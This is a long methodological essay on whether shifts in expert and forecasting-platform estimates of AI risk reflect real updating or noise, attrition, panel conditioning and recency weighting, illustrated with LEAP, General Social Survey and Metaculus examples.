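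Conditions had changed as well, since participants in the later survey received no reward for accuracy and didn't discuss their answers. Some may have replied before the release of ChatGPT and others after it, so studying its effect would require the date of each response. Forecasts of economic growth are also an imperfect guide to beliefs about AI risk, because someone might expect AI to bring rapid growth and no catastrophe, or a catastrophe before growth could speed up.

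The Forecasting Research Institute has also studied whether people change their AI risk estimates when they hear opposing arguments. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, it brought together 22 people with very different views. The concerned group, all experts, gave a 20% probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Neither group moved substantially towards the other.

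That study is more relevant to how individuals update than the growth comparison is, because it tracked AI risk estimates. But it measured the effect of structured debate on people chosen because they disagreed, so it provides little evidence about how a typical expert's views change over several years. An average change in percentage points can also mislead when the groups' estimates are so far apart. If a sceptic doubled their estimate from 0.12% to 0.24% and a concerned expert lowered theirs from 20% to 19.88%, the average change would be zero, even though only the sceptic had seriously reconsidered.

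A later follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, scored the original forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. These scores measure the accuracy of forecasts made in 2022, not whether participants have since changed their AI risk estimates. None of the follow-ups appears to compare the same participants' risk estimates before and after ChatGPT.

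The organisers could still send the 169 participants the original AI risk questions, in their original wording and answer format. If 24% replied, as in the 2019 re-contact study, there would be about 40 matched respondents, enough to detect an average change of 0.44 standard deviations. If two-thirds replied, there would be about 113, enough to detect a change of 0.26 standard deviations.

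## Separating updating from noise, dropout and the effect of being surveyed

Someone who estimates AI risk at 10% one year and 15% the next may have changed their mind, or may just have picked a different round number. Panels also lose members, and those who stay may answer differently because they have already considered the questions. These problems distort results in different directions, so each needs its own check.

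### Random error

The usual model treats an answer *y* as a belief *b* plus a random error *e*, which averages zero. The change in a person's answer between two waves is then

*y*₂ − *y*₁ = (*b*₂ − *b*₁) + (*e*₂ − *e*₁)

If the errors are independent of each other and of people's beliefs, and have a standard deviation of *s* in each wave, the variance of the observed changes is the variance of the real changes plus 2*s*². Noise therefore makes individuals look more changeable than they are, but it doesn't bias the average change.

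In LEAP's figures on AI's expected impact by 2040, 26% of participants moved by more than one level on the Technological Richter Scale over nine months. Noise alone could produce this figure, even if nobody had changed their mind. In a bell curve, 26% of values lie more than 1.13 standard deviations from the centre, so changes centred on zero would need a standard deviation of 1/1.13, or about 0.89 levels. Each change is the difference between two answers, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.89/√2, or about 0.63 levels, in each answer would be enough.

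With less noise, more of the movement must be real. The table assumes that real changes also follow a bell curve centred on zero:

| Standard deviation of noise in each answer | Share of people whose belief really moved by more than one level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26% |
| 0.3 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 6% |
| 0.63 | 0% |

Noise of 0.63 levels would be a lot for a careful respondent. To change their expected level that much, they would have to move 63 percentage points of probability up one level, or 21 points from level 7 to level 10. So some of the movement is probably real, but the published shares can't show how much.

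The evidence for a shift in the group as a whole is stronger. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the share of matched experts who thought "technology of the century" the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. If noise was equally large in both waves and nobody's beliefs changed, that share should have stayed about the same.

#### Measuring the noise

The organisers could estimate the noise by asking some members the same question again two or three weeks later, before many of them have had reason to reconsider. Suppose 100 members answer twice and the differences between their answers have a standard deviation of 0.5 levels. Dividing by √2 gives noise of 0.35 levels in each answer. This noise would account for about a third of the variance in the nine-month changes, and the rest would be evidence that beliefs had changed.

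If the interval between repeated questions is too short, people remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes the noise look smaller and real change look larger. If it is too long, some real change gets counted as noise. *Repeated Measure Designs in Survey Experiments* notes that researchers usually space repeated questions as far apart as possible to make the repetition less obvious, although closer spacing might reduce the noise that builds up between them.

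Written explanations can also help separate updating from noise. LEAP's experts explain their forecasts in an average of 92 words, according to Murphy and colleagues. If a member raises a forecast and cites a development they had not mentioned before, they are more likely to have changed their mind than if they give the same reasons with a different number. This is weaker evidence than a retest, because people can also invent reasons for an arbitrary answer.

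### Regression to the mean

Noise leaves the average for the whole panel unbiased, but it distorts comparisons between people who started with high and low answers. As an illustration, suppose that the mean AI risk estimate is 15% in both waves, that the spread of answers also stays the same, and that a person's two answers have a correlation of 0.6. Nobody changes their mind, so only noise keeps the correlation below 1. If the relationship between the answers is a straight line, people who first said 40% will give an average second answer of

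15 + 0.6 × (40 − 15) = 30%

Some people who said 40% do believe the risk is 40%, but others believe it is lower and happened to answer too high. Fewer believe it is higher and happened to answer too low, because higher beliefs are rarer. The group's errors therefore average more than zero in the first wave. In the second wave, the errors are new and average zero, so the group's mean falls by ten points.

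At the low end, people who first said 1% will average 6.6% the next time. Noise alone could therefore lead an analyst to report that the most worried respondents revised downward, that the sceptics became far more worried, and that the two sides were converging.

Grouping people by their second-wave answer instead of their first exposes the problem. In the same illustration, people who said 40% in the second wave averaged 30% in the first, so the most worried would appear to have revised upward. If a pattern reverses in this way, regression to the mean is a likely explanation.

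To avoid regression to the mean, the analyst can group people by a separate, earlier answer. In a three-wave panel, the analyst would group people by their first-wave answers and measure change from the second wave to the third. If beliefs had not changed, people who said 40% in the first wave might average 30% in both later waves, so the measured change would be zero. If their average instead fell from 30% to 25%, the errors that put them in the group could not explain the five-point drop.

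With only two waves, the analyst can use a short-interval retest to calculate how far noise alone would move each group, then subtract that from the observed change. The correlation between the two main waves is unsuitable for this because real changes of mind also lower it.

In *The Geometry of Belief Change*, Epstein (2025) shows that a first answer away from the middle of a scale leaves more room to move in one direction than the other. Someone who starts at 1% can fall by only one point but rise by 99. Even if as many sceptics halve their estimates as double them, the group's mean goes up.

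### Lasting change or passing movement

Even a real change of mind may not last. Someone who has just read an alarming article may give a high estimate that week and return to their usual answer by the next survey. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two models of how people's answers develop:

Active updating: *y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ

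Settled dispositions: *y*ₜ = *U* + *v*ₜ

In the first model, a person's answer is their previous answer plus the effect *v* of whatever has happened since, so changes tend to last. In the second, each person has a fixed baseline *U*, and noise and passing events move their answers away from it only temporarily.

Telling the models apart takes at least three waves. Suppose someone says 5% and then 20%. Active updating predicts a third answer of about 20%, while settled dispositions predicts about 12.5%, the average of the first two. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimate how well the first two answers predict the third:

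expected *y*₃ = α + β[φ*y*₂ + (1 − φ)*y*₁]

The coefficient β measures how well the first two answers predict the third, and φ is the weight on the second answer. If φ is 0.5, the first answer is as informative as the second, which fits settled dispositions. The closer φ is to 1, the stronger the evidence of lasting change.

#### What the test found

Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, whose panels interviewed the same American adults three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. For 75 questions, the data favored settled dispositions, and most estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6.

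One question asked whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it in all three waves, 257 changed their answer between the first two, and 147 of those gave the new answer again in the third. Noise alone would have led about 129 people to repeat their new answer, and Kiley and Vaisey count the other 18 as evidence of lasting change. The true number could be about twice as high. If 37 people had really changed their minds and half of the other 220 had repeated their new answer by chance, the total would also have been 147. Even then, fewer than 2% of the sample would have made a lasting change, although more than 11% changed their answer between the first two waves.

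The order of people's answers shows the logic of the test without a regression. If people have fixed baselines and conditions are the same in each wave, an odd answer is equally likely to come first, second or third. Vaisey and Keskintürk (2024), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Using Panel Data*, give the number of people with each pattern for two questions from the same survey:

| Answers in the three waves | Legalise marijuana | Allow abortion for any reason |
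|---|---|---|
| No, no, yes | 153 | 115 |
| No, yes, no | 75 | 101 |
| Yes, no, no | 65 | 118 |
| No, yes, yes | 115 | 115 |
| Yes, no, yes | 71 | 99 |
| Yes, yes, no | 54 | 91 |
| Same answer every time | 1,615 | 1,705 |

On abortion, the order of answers made little difference, although 27% of people changed their answer at least once. On marijuana, patterns that ended in "yes" were much more common than the same patterns in reverse, which suggests that some people came to support legalisation and kept that view.

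Identifying which people changed their minds is much harder. In the published version of their paper, Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2026) ran a million simulations that varied how many people changed, how far, in which direction, and how reliable their answers were. In most of the 911 simulations that best matched the survey answers about marijuana, opinion moved towards legalisation. But some involved small changes among many people, and others large changes among a few. When they tested their method on simulated data in which they knew who had changed, it correctly identified only 36% to 61% of those people. The best result came from data modelled on a survey with 17 waves.

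#### Does the finding apply to AI risk?

In a second paper, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) tested the same questions with a method that makes fuller use of all three answers, and analysed each panel separately. The settled dispositions model fitted better in 71% of the 536 cases and the active updating model in 16%. The rest were inconclusive.

The main reply is *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch 2023), which argues that short panels miss gradual change. Using 428 measures of attitudes and values from six long-running panels in five countries, Lersch found that people change in lasting ways, but that these changes are small compared with the stable differences between people. Keskintürk (2024) points out in *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* that both sides expect adults to change little, so the amount of change can't show what causes it. He found that events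 such as marriage and unemployment had no substantive effect on political views.

Most of these questions concern politics, religion and family life, on which many adults have held views for decades. AI risk is closer to the exceptions, where Kiley and Vaisey found evidence of active updating. These included all six questions about gay rights, a prominent issue on which leading politicians were changing their positions. They also included questions whose subject had changed. For confidence in the executive branch, φ was 0.95 in the panel during which Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush, but 0.57 in the panel that fell entirely within Obama's presidency. AI systems have also changed greatly since 2022, so a researcher's new estimate is more likely to last than a new answer about abortion.

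The test would miss an event that raised everyone's estimate by the same amount, because the shift would appear in α and not in φ, so analysts should report the average change as well. Applying the test to LEAP would require at least one more round of its question about AI's impact by 2040 and two more of its catastrophe questions.

### People who leave the panel

Attrition can bias a panel in either direction. As in open polls, people who stop worrying about AI may drop out, which makes the group look more worried than it is. If the most alarmed members leave because they are busy campaigning, the group looks less worried than it is. Other people drop out without deciding to, because the organisers lose contact with them. NIMLAS's *Attrition Research Review* (2026) describes locating participants as the first step in keeping them, and notes that their contact details may change between waves.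 A researcher who moves from a university to an AI company may lose the email address the organisers have, and may also have changed their views on AI.

According to the *Practical Guide to Dealing with Attrition in Political Science Experiments* (2023), researchers have mostly ignored attrition. A basic check for LEAP would be to publish the average first forecast of experts who didn't return, alongside the average of 7.86 for those who did. If the two groups differ, the organisers can give more weight to stayers who resemble the leavers.

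However, people who leave a panel and people who stay can start out alike and then diverge. In a panel with three or more waves, the analyst can check for this by comparing how much estimates changed between the first two waves among people who left after the second wave and among people who stayed. If the leavers' estimates were already falling faster, the later results probably understate the fall.

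#### Setting bounds

The current views of people who dropped out are unknown, but an analyst can calculate how much they could affect the result. Suppose that 70 of 100 people return and their mean risk estimate falls from 10% to 8%, while the 30 who dropped out also averaged 10% at first. If those 30 could now average anything from 0% to 100%, the average change for the original group could be anywhere from −4.4 to +25.6 percentage points.

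Such extremes are hardly believable, so a more realistic limit is useful. If the leavers' average moved by no more than five points in either direction, the change for the whole group is between −2.9 and +0.1 points. A fall then looks likely, but a rise of up to 0.1 points is still possible.

In LEAP, at most 135 of the 399 experts and superforecasters are missing from the matched group. Among the matched members, 15% raised their forecast of AI's impact by more than one level. Across all 399, the share could range from 10%, if none of the missing members did, to 44%, if they all did.

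The average change is less sensitive to the missing experts. The matched experts, at least 204 of them, raised their expected level by an average of 0.20. The missing experts would have had to lower theirs by an average of at least 0.30 to cancel this rise. That seems unlikely, since both groups saw the same developments in AI.

The organisers could narrow these bounds by contacting a random sample of the people who dropped out and asking them only the key question. Someone who no longer wants to take a 44-minute survey may still be willing to answer a question that takes one minute.

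#### Refreshment samples

Many panels recruit new members in later waves to replace those who have left. If the organisers recruit this refreshment sample in the same way as the original panel, its first answers show what the panel might look like without attrition. A large gap between the answers of new members and stayers suggests that the stayers no longer represent the population.

The gap alone doesn't show why stayers and new members answer differently. The stayers may be an unusual group, or earlier surveys may have affected their answers. The population may also have gained new researchers since the panel began. If so, the organisers should compare the stayers only with new members who would have been eligible at the start.

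### The effect of earlier surveys

Answering a question can prompt people to look up the subject, notice news about it or think harder about their view. This form of panel conditioning can move a panel's average when nothing has changed in the wider population. Kiley and Vaisey also describe the opposite effect, in which people repeat their old answer to seem consistent and so hide real change.

Kim and Binder, in *Learning-through-Survey in Inflation Expectations*, found a large effect of being surveyed in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's monthly survey of American households. The survey has about 1,300 respondents a month, about 150 of them new, and each person can take part for up to 12 months. After one interview, people's forecasts of inflation over the next year were 1.2 percentage points lower. By the twelfth interview, their forecasts were 2.6 points lower than at the start,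 and their uncertainty had fallen by 34%.

Kim and Binder controlled for lasting differences between people and for changes in conditions over time. To keep attrition from distorting the result, they analyzed only people who completed all 12 interviews. They found similar effects among people who skipped months and among those who took part fewer than six times, so the learning wasn't limited to the most committed respondents.

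Households tend to overestimate inflation, and their forecasts became more accurate as they learned. The effect was larger among people who were very uncertain at first and smaller among those with more education. It was also much smaller for forecasts of people's own earnings, which they presumably already followed closely.

The size of the effect varies between surveys. In the University of Michigan's consumer survey, which interviews people at most twice, six months apart, repeat respondents' forecasts were only 0.3 points lower than those of new respondents. Kim and Binder also cite research that found statistically significant conditioning in only about 12% of selected core questions in the General Social Survey, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Monthly surveys on a subject people rarely think about therefore seem most at risk.

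Conditioning can change how people respond to news, which matters more for trends than an equal shift in every wave would. When oil prices halved in 2014 and early 2015, new respondents adjusted their inflation forecasts to petrol prices about 50% more strongly than the most experienced respondents did. In March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, new respondents expected inflation of 11.5% on average, compared with 2.4% among people who had answered before, so a panel of only repeat respondents would have missed most of the alarm.

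The two surveys have since drifted apart. Gorodnichenko and Coibion (2025), in *What's happening with inflation expectations?*, describe a major gap, with expected inflation high in the Michigan survey and low and steady in the New York panel. Conditioning could contribute to a gap in this direction, but the surveys also differ in other ways.

#### Using a fresh control group

The cleanest way to measure conditioning is to draw one random sample at the start, then survey half of it in both waves and the other half only in the second. Suppose the mean AI risk estimate falls from 12% to 9% in the half surveyed twice, while the half surveyed once averages 11%. If attrition is negligible, the population's mean estimate fell by about one point, and being surveyed in the first wave caused the other two points of the fall in the half surveyed twice.

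If many people drop out, the panel will contain only those willing to return, while the fresh group will also include people who wouldn't. A study of the General Social Survey avoided this problem by comparing the 2008 answers of people interviewed in 2006 and 2008 with those of people interviewed in 2008 and 2010. Everyone in both groups returned for a second interview, but in 2008 only the first group had been interviewed before.

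Such a comparison needs many people because it is less precise than comparing each person's answers over time. If AI risk estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, a study needs nearly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point effect. No expert panel is that large. LEAP's sample of about 1,400 members of the public comes close, but a result for the public might not apply to experts, who already know much more about AI.

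#### Panels that share members' reasoning

Expert AI panels give their members more to learn from than an ordinary opinion poll does. LEAP's members write explanations and see background figures, such as an estimate that generative AI assisted 2% of American working hours. Some questions also ask them to predict other members' views. The Forecasting Research Institute says that in at least one case, the organisers asked for free-text answers on subjects such as AI's cognitive limitations, then turned the most common answers into a question for the next wave. The institute also publishes each wave's forecasts with an analysis of members' reasoning, which members can read before the next survey.

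All this probably makes the forecasts better informed, which is a reasonable aim for a panel that advises policymakers. But members' views may also develop differently from those of experts who never joined. A member who raises an estimate after reading a colleague's argument has changed their mind, but this doesn't show that experts outside the panel have done the same. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament went further by putting participants in teams and rewarding useful arguments.

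The topics of earlier waves may also affect answers. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed its panel about AI's benefits since it first asked about catastrophe. If it now repeats the catastrophe questions, many members will have thought about good outcomes more closely than they had before their first answers.

If panel members are influencing one another, their estimates may move towards the panel's published median and become less spread out overall. Regression to the mean also pulls extreme answers towards the middle, but other people's answers become more extreme at the same time, so the overall spread stays about the same. A shrinking spread would therefore suggest that members were either influencing one another or all responding to the same news.

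An experiment could separate these explanations. In a reply to critics, Murphy, one of LEAP's organisers, said that the panel already includes tests of question framing and of the setting in which members answer. The organisers could add a test in which a random half of the members receive a summary of the panel's forecasts and reasoning before answering a repeated question, and the rest receive it afterwards. If only the first group moved towards the median, the summary would be the likely cause. Some members of the second group might already have read the published results, so the experiment would tend to understate the summary's effect.

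## Reading forecasting platforms whose users come and go

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus keep a dated record of every revision, which is more than most panels collect. But the public combined forecast can change a lot even when nobody has revised their own.

### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Metaculus calls its combined figure the community prediction. The current FAQ describes it as a median that favors recent forecasts. The platform keeps only each user's latest forecast, ranks these from oldest to newest, and gives them weights according to their rank. An earlier version of the FAQ gave the weights as

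*w*(*n*) ∝ e^√*n*

where *n* is 1 for the oldest forecast and goes up by one for each newer forecast. The calculations below use this formula.

With 354 forecasts, the newest counts about 250 times as much as the one in the middle of the ranking, and the newest 25 account for just over half of the total weight. The imbalance grows with the number of users, so the newest fifth of forecasts account for about 87% of the weight when there are 354 and about 99% when there are 1,770.

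This makes sense for a platform that wants its figure to respond quickly to news, but it also lets a small group of recent arrivals outweigh all earlier users.

The FAQ gives an example in which the community prediction, here the median, falls by 20 points although no user revises a forecast. On the first day of a question, Alex says 80% and Bailey says 60%, so the median is 70%. Cedar joins on the second day with 20%, and the median falls to 60%. Bailey withdraws after the third day, and it falls to 50%.

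#### Old forecasts

A forecast can stay in a platform's aggregate forecast long after the user last thought about the question. To limit this, Metaculus now withdraws forecasts automatically unless users renew them. By default this happens after 10% of the question's lifetime, though users can change the percentage. Metaculus emails a reminder beforehand, and the withdrawal doesn't change the community prediction for earlier dates.

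Because the limit depends on the question's lifetime, forecasts stay in the figure much longer on long questions than on short ones. Suppose that two questions about AI catastrophe open in January 2023, one closing at the end of 2030 and the other at the end of 2099. The default removes a forecast after less than ten months on the first question and after almost eight years on the second. By 2026, users who had not updated their forecasts since the opening month would be counted only in the second figure, so an analyst who compared the two trends would be comparing different groups of people.

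Metaculus users can also click a button to resubmit their old forecast as a new prediction, according to *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions*. Reaffirming is useful evidence that a user still holds a view, but it also moves their forecast to the top of the ranking. If 13 of a question's 100 users reaffirmed one after another, they would hold about 53% of the weight under the earlier formula. If those 13 also had the highest estimates, the community prediction would jump to one of their estimates, even though none of the 100 users had changed their mind.

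### The April 2022 shift

In April 2022 the community prediction for when "weakly general AI" would arrive moved sharply earlier. The question was about a single system that could do several things, such as pass a Turing test, score well on a university entrance exam and play video games. Although this prediction was about timing rather than AI risk, the problem of interpretation is the same.

The predicted date fell by six years, to 2036. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) reports a subsequent drop that looks larger, from around the 2040s to 2033, and calls it the sharpest correction in the question's two-year history. The predicted date had also been 2033 in 2020, before it drifted later.

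Three AI advances had just appeared: the image generator DALL-E 2, the language model PaLM, and the Chinchilla paper, which suggested that developers had been training their models inefficiently. Astral Codex Ten questioned whether these could justify halving the remaining time, because the previous decade had produced four or five developments that seemed as exciting. It suggested that alarm might have spread among forecasters instead. Many Metaculus AI forecasters also read LessWrong, where the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had recently published a very pessimistic post.

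Other commentators noticed that the number of forecasters on the question had risen from 284 to 354 within a month, with about 60 of the new ones arriving in a few days. They asked whether earlier users had moved their dates or new users with shorter timelines had joined. This is a separate issue from what caused the shift, since Yudkowsky's post, for example, could have led existing users to revise their dates or brought alarmed readers to the question for the first time.

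#### Could the new users explain all of it?

If none of the 284 earlier users revised or withdrew, the 70 newcomers would have the newest forecasts. They would make up a fifth of the users but have about 87% of the weight.

For a question about a date, the platform took a weighted average of the probability distributions that users submitted. The community's date was the point by which this average gave a 50% chance of arrival. The community's probability of arrival before any fixed year was therefore a weighted mean of users' probabilities, so the entry-and-exit identity applies to it, with shares of weight in place of shares of people.

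As an illustration, suppose the earlier users together gave a 40% probability to arrival before 2036. To bring the combined figure to 50%, the newcomers would have had to give an average of about 51%:

0.125 × 40 + 0.875 × 51.4 = 50

If every user had counted equally, the newcomers would have needed an average of about 91%:

0.802 × 40 + 0.198 × 90.6 = 50

The first requirement is easy to meet, because new users would only have to expect weakly general AI around 2036. They could therefore have produced the whole six-year drop even if no existing user had changed their forecast. To meet the second requirement, they would have to be nearly certain.

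Existing users could also have produced the shift. If 25 of them had revised their forecasts after the newcomers joined, those 25 forecasts would have carried slightly more weight than the other 329 combined. The increase in forecasters shows that a change in membership could have been enough to produce the shift, but not that it did.

An unweighted series, which counts every user equally, would help distinguish these explanations. If its date also fell by about six years, many earlier users must have revised their forecasts, unless the newcomers were extraordinarily confident. If it barely moved, the drop in the published date came mostly from a small number of recent forecasts, some of which could still have been revisions. Only individual histories would show how many were. The commentators had only the number of forecasters, and Astral Codex Ten didn't present any histories either, so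 neither could settle the question.

The distinction may not matter much to someone who only wants the best available forecast, because newcomers can bring information that existing users lack. But a claim that forecasters changed their minds depends on it.

#### The same check for 2023 to 2026

A shift in the forecast on an AI catastrophe question between 2023 and 2026 would be harder to interpret than a shift over one month, because users have more time to come and go. The platform has also attracted large groups of new users. Metaculus (2025) reports that over 3,000 people had joined that year's forecasting contest with Astral Codex Ten, twice as many as the year before. If even a few hundred of them went on to forecast a long-running AI question, they could largely determine its overall forecast.

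Suppose a catastrophe question had 300 forecasters and a community prediction of 5% in 2023, and 300 more people had joined by 2026. If none of the original forecasters had returned, the newcomers would hold more than 99.8% of the weight in the community prediction. A rise to 10% would then reflect the newcomers' opinions and reveal almost nothing about whether the original 300 had become more worried.

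If the platform automatically withdrew the original users' forecasts during those three years, even an unweighted median would exclude them. The analyst therefore needs to know how many 2023 forecasts still counted in 2026, as well as how many people had joined.

The rule for combining forecasts also has to be the same at both dates. Metaculus used to publish a second figure, the Metaculus Prediction, which weighted users differently using a statistical model. It stopped supporting this figure in November 2024. A graph that switches from one figure to the other could show a jump even if no individual forecast changed.

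### What studies of professional forecasters found

Economists have examined turnover most closely in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Engelberg and colleagues found that many absences from this panel were temporary. A member who responded in one quarter had an 83% chance of responding in the next, and a member who missed a quarter had a 50% chance of returning in the next.

Turnover matters in this survey because some members forecast very differently from each other. Engelberg and colleagues follow two of them from 2000 to 2006. One was always fairly certain about future inflation, while the other spread probability widely and nearly always expected higher inflation. They missed 18 and 14 of the 56 requested forecasts, so the panel's average sometimes included only one of the two.

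Engelberg and colleagues therefore warn against using the series of averages or medians to measure how forecasters' expectations changed, unless the researcher knows why people join, skip surveys or leave. They recommend following each forecaster over time and urge the Philadelphia Fed to publish quarterly arrow plots like the one they drew for September 2001.

The Fed has occasionally acknowledged the problem. In early 2007 it noted that new members expected lower inflation than those who had answered before, and that this had contributed to a fall in the panel's long-term forecast. In 2004 its staff had considered an experimental panel of people who had answered every survey since 1999, but nobody had.

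#### Keeping the group fixed

For researchers who still want a single figure, Engelberg and colleagues suggest comparing the same group of people at both dates. The simplest group is everyone who answered both surveys. A larger one is everyone who answered at least one, with the missing answers limited by assuming that no unobserved change was larger than the largest observed change in the same direction. For example, if members who answered twice changed their forecasts by −1 to +2 percentage points, someone who said 3% and then left would now say between 2% and 5%, and someone who joined with 3% would earlier have said between 1% and 4%.

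Turnover hardly distorted the median inflation forecast, which showed almost the same changes among the people who answered both times as in the full, shifting panel. But turnover reversed the apparent change in uncertainty in 1998–1999 and 2001–2002. The published series, which uses the full panel, suggested that forecasters became less certain about inflation, while those who answered both times became more certain.

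Clements (2021), in *Do survey joiners and leavers differ from regular participants?*, studied 96 quarterly surveys from 1991 to 2014 and found an average of 1.4 first-time members per survey, out of about 39 respondents. Engelberg and colleagues counted about ten arrivals because they included anyone who hadn't answered a year earlier, so many of their arrivals were probably regular members returning after an absence.

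New members' forecasts of growth and inflation were not consistently higher or lower than those of experienced members, which suggests that recruitment had little effect on the panel's central forecasts. But new members reported more uncertainty in three of the four quarters of the year, and their probability forecasts for inflation were less accurate, especially when Clements allowed for gradual learning. Members about to leave made less accurate growth forecasts. Their average squared error when forecasting the current quarter was about 50% higher than usual.

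Some of these differences depend on the method. After Clements controlled for lasting differences between individuals, the evidence that newcomers' inflation forecasts were less accurate weakened, and the evidence about leavers' inflation forecasts disappeared. With so few newcomers and leavers, it is hard to distinguish the effect of being new from the habits of the particular people who joined.

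Clements also questions the limits that Engelberg and colleagues place on missing answers. If people who skip a survey differ systematically from those who answer, their views could have changed more than any views recorded in the data. He cites research suggesting that fewer forecasters answer the European Central Bank's survey when uncertainty is high, which is when their views may be changing most.

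#### A good forecast can be a poor measure of change

Capistrán and Timmermann studied turnover to find which way of combining forecasts best predicts the economy. Methods that weight each forecaster separately need a long record of forecasts from the same people, and they perform worse when people keep entering and leaving. The simple average is less affected because it uses everyone's answer. In a test on 14 economic series, it beat most of the alternatives.

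Correcting the average for its past errors improved the forecasts for around half of the series. The correction multiplies the average by one number and adds another, with both numbers chosen to fit past outcomes. Because it uses only the average, it can't show whether a change came from new members or from revised forecasts.

Capistrán and Timmermann also tried filling gaps in the records of members who left and later returned. They modeled each person's forecast as a gradually drifting level plus random noise. The filled-in values can help when estimating weights for combining forecasts, but an analyst shouldn't count them as evidence of updating, because they depend on an assumption about how those people's views developed while they were away.

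The economists' results show that high turnover can have little effect on a panel's central forecast when newcomers resemble existing members and everyone counts equally. This is only partly reassuring for readers of Metaculus, where neither condition clearly held in April 2022. Seventy people joined within a month, possibly because of the same news that made them expect AI sooner, and the platform gave the most weight to the latest forecasts.

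### Following a fixed group of users

An analyst with access to individual forecast histories can check directly, instead of guessing, whether beliefs or the sample changed. In an invented example of a question about AI catastrophe, the forecasts at the first date are A, B, C, D and E, from oldest to newest. At the second date, they are A, C, D, E, F and G, in the same order.

| User | First date | Second date | What happened in between |
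|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 2% | No activity |
| B | 5% | – | Forecast expired |
| C | 10% | 10% | No activity |
| D | 5% | 3% | Revised |
| E | 5% | 5% | Reaffirmed |
| F | – | 15% | Joined |
| G | – | 20% | Joined |

Under the earlier Metaculus formula, the community prediction triples from 5% to 15%. The only person who revised a forecast lowered it.

#### Step 1: Obtain the histories

The analyst needs every forecast and withdrawal on the question, with its date and an account identifier, because the latest forecasts don't show what a user thought at the first date. The records should also show whether a user withdrew a forecast or it expired automatically. Metaculus leaves bots out of the community prediction by default, and the analyst should leave them out at both dates.

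#### Step 2: Choose the cohort

Here, a cohort is a fixed group of users whom the analyst follows from one date to the other. The broadest cohort is everyone with a forecast in the calculation at both dates. In the example, these users are A, C, D and E, and their median falls from 5% to 4%.

It is better not to require continuous activity between the dates, because such a rule can quickly empty a panel, as the Philadelphia Fed found when it looked for people who had answered every survey. But the analyst should choose the dates and the rule before looking at the results, since choosing them afterwards makes it easy to find a group that moved in the desired direction.

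#### Step 3: Separate revision from silence

A and C have the same forecasts as before, but their opinions may have changed. They could have lost interest in the question or forgotten about it. E confirmed the old forecast, so there is better evidence that E's view is unchanged.

A stricter cohort would therefore include only people who submitted or reaffirmed a forecast shortly before each date, for example within 30 days. If D and E meet that condition, the reliable sample has only two people, one of whom revised downward. The analyst can report the silent users separately, as people whose current views are unknown.

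Limiting the cohort to active users also introduces a bias, because people are more likely to return to a question when they have something to change. The share who revised will therefore probably be higher among active users than among all users. Reporting the share for both groups shows how much the result depends on which group is used.

The dates of the revisions also matter. Users can usually see the community prediction, so an influx of newcomers might shift it and lead existing users to revise their own forecasts. Those revisions would be partly a response to the change in membership. If most existing users revised before the newcomers arrived, the influx can't explain most of the revisions.

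#### Step 4: Calculate what joiners and leavers contributed

For a mean, the entry-and-exit identity gives the contributions directly. For a weighted median, the analyst can recalculate the figure with some of the users removed or restored:

| Calculation at the second date | Result |
|---|---|
| Published figure | 15% |
| Without the joiners F and G | 5% |
| With B's expired forecast restored | 10% |
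| With D's revision undone | 15% |

Removing the joiners eliminates the whole rise. Restoring B's expired forecast instead eliminates half of it. D's revision made no difference to the published figure. Losing B's forecast mattered only because F and G had joined, so the effects overlap and add up to more than the total change. The analyst should therefore report each recalculation instead of presenting the effects as shares of the change.

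The method of Engelberg and colleagues gives another check. The four people with forecasts at both dates changed by between −2 and 0 points. If the other three changed by amounts in the same range, B would now say between 3% and 5%, F would earlier have said between 15% and 17%, and G between 20% and 22%. The median for all seven people is then 5% at both dates. Four people are too few to set believable limits, but the calculation shows how a published figure can triple when the median forecast of a fixed group hasn't changed.

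#### Step 5: Compare weighted and unweighted medians

Without recency weights, the median in the example rises from 5% to 7.5%, a quarter of the published increase. A gap this large suggests that the published change depends heavily on who forecast last.

A small gap doesn't prove that individuals updated, because joiners and leavers affect the unweighted median too. This comparison is a useful first test when only combined figures are available, but it can't replace following a fixed cohort.

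### What data Metaculus releases

Metaculus (2023) announced an interface for downloading combined forecasts on more than 7,000 questions. According to Metaculus' documentation, registered users can download a question's history in weighted and unweighted form, with the number of forecasters contributing at each point. The default download includes only the weighted version, so analysts have to request the unweighted one. MetaculR, an R package, also reports community medians with and without recency weighting.

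These histories can contain hundreds of dated values. Each is a new calculation of the combined figure, mostly from the same forecasts as the one before, so the values shouldn't be mistaken for hundreds of separate forecasts.

The platform also publishes two counts that allow a rough test: the number of people who have forecast on a question and the total number of forecasts, according to Metaculus' notes for developers. Suppose that between two dates the first count rises by 70 and the second by 75. The newcomers must have made at least 70 of the new forecasts, so existing users can have made at most five. A change in the community prediction would then not be the result of many existing users revising their forecasts.

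The test works in only one direction. If the total had risen by 400, existing users might have made as many as 330 of the new forecasts, but newcomers could also have revised their own forecasts several times. Reaffirmations add to the uncertainty because they count as new forecasts even though their values haven't changed.

Access to individual records is more limited. The documentation describes a file with individual as well as combined forecasts, but only accounts Metaculus has approved can request particular users' forecasts. niplav, who wrote a software library for comparing forecasting datasets, says that researchers can ask Metaculus for its private data. A researcher with that access could do the fixed-cohort analysis, which a journalist can't do from the public graph alone.

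Public comments provide limited evidence of whether individuals changed their forecasts. Users can attach their latest forecast to a comment, which also shows their username and the date, so two such comments from the same person can document a revision. But people who explain their forecasts in public are unlikely to be typical of everyone forecasting on the question, and those who change their minds may be especially keen to comment.

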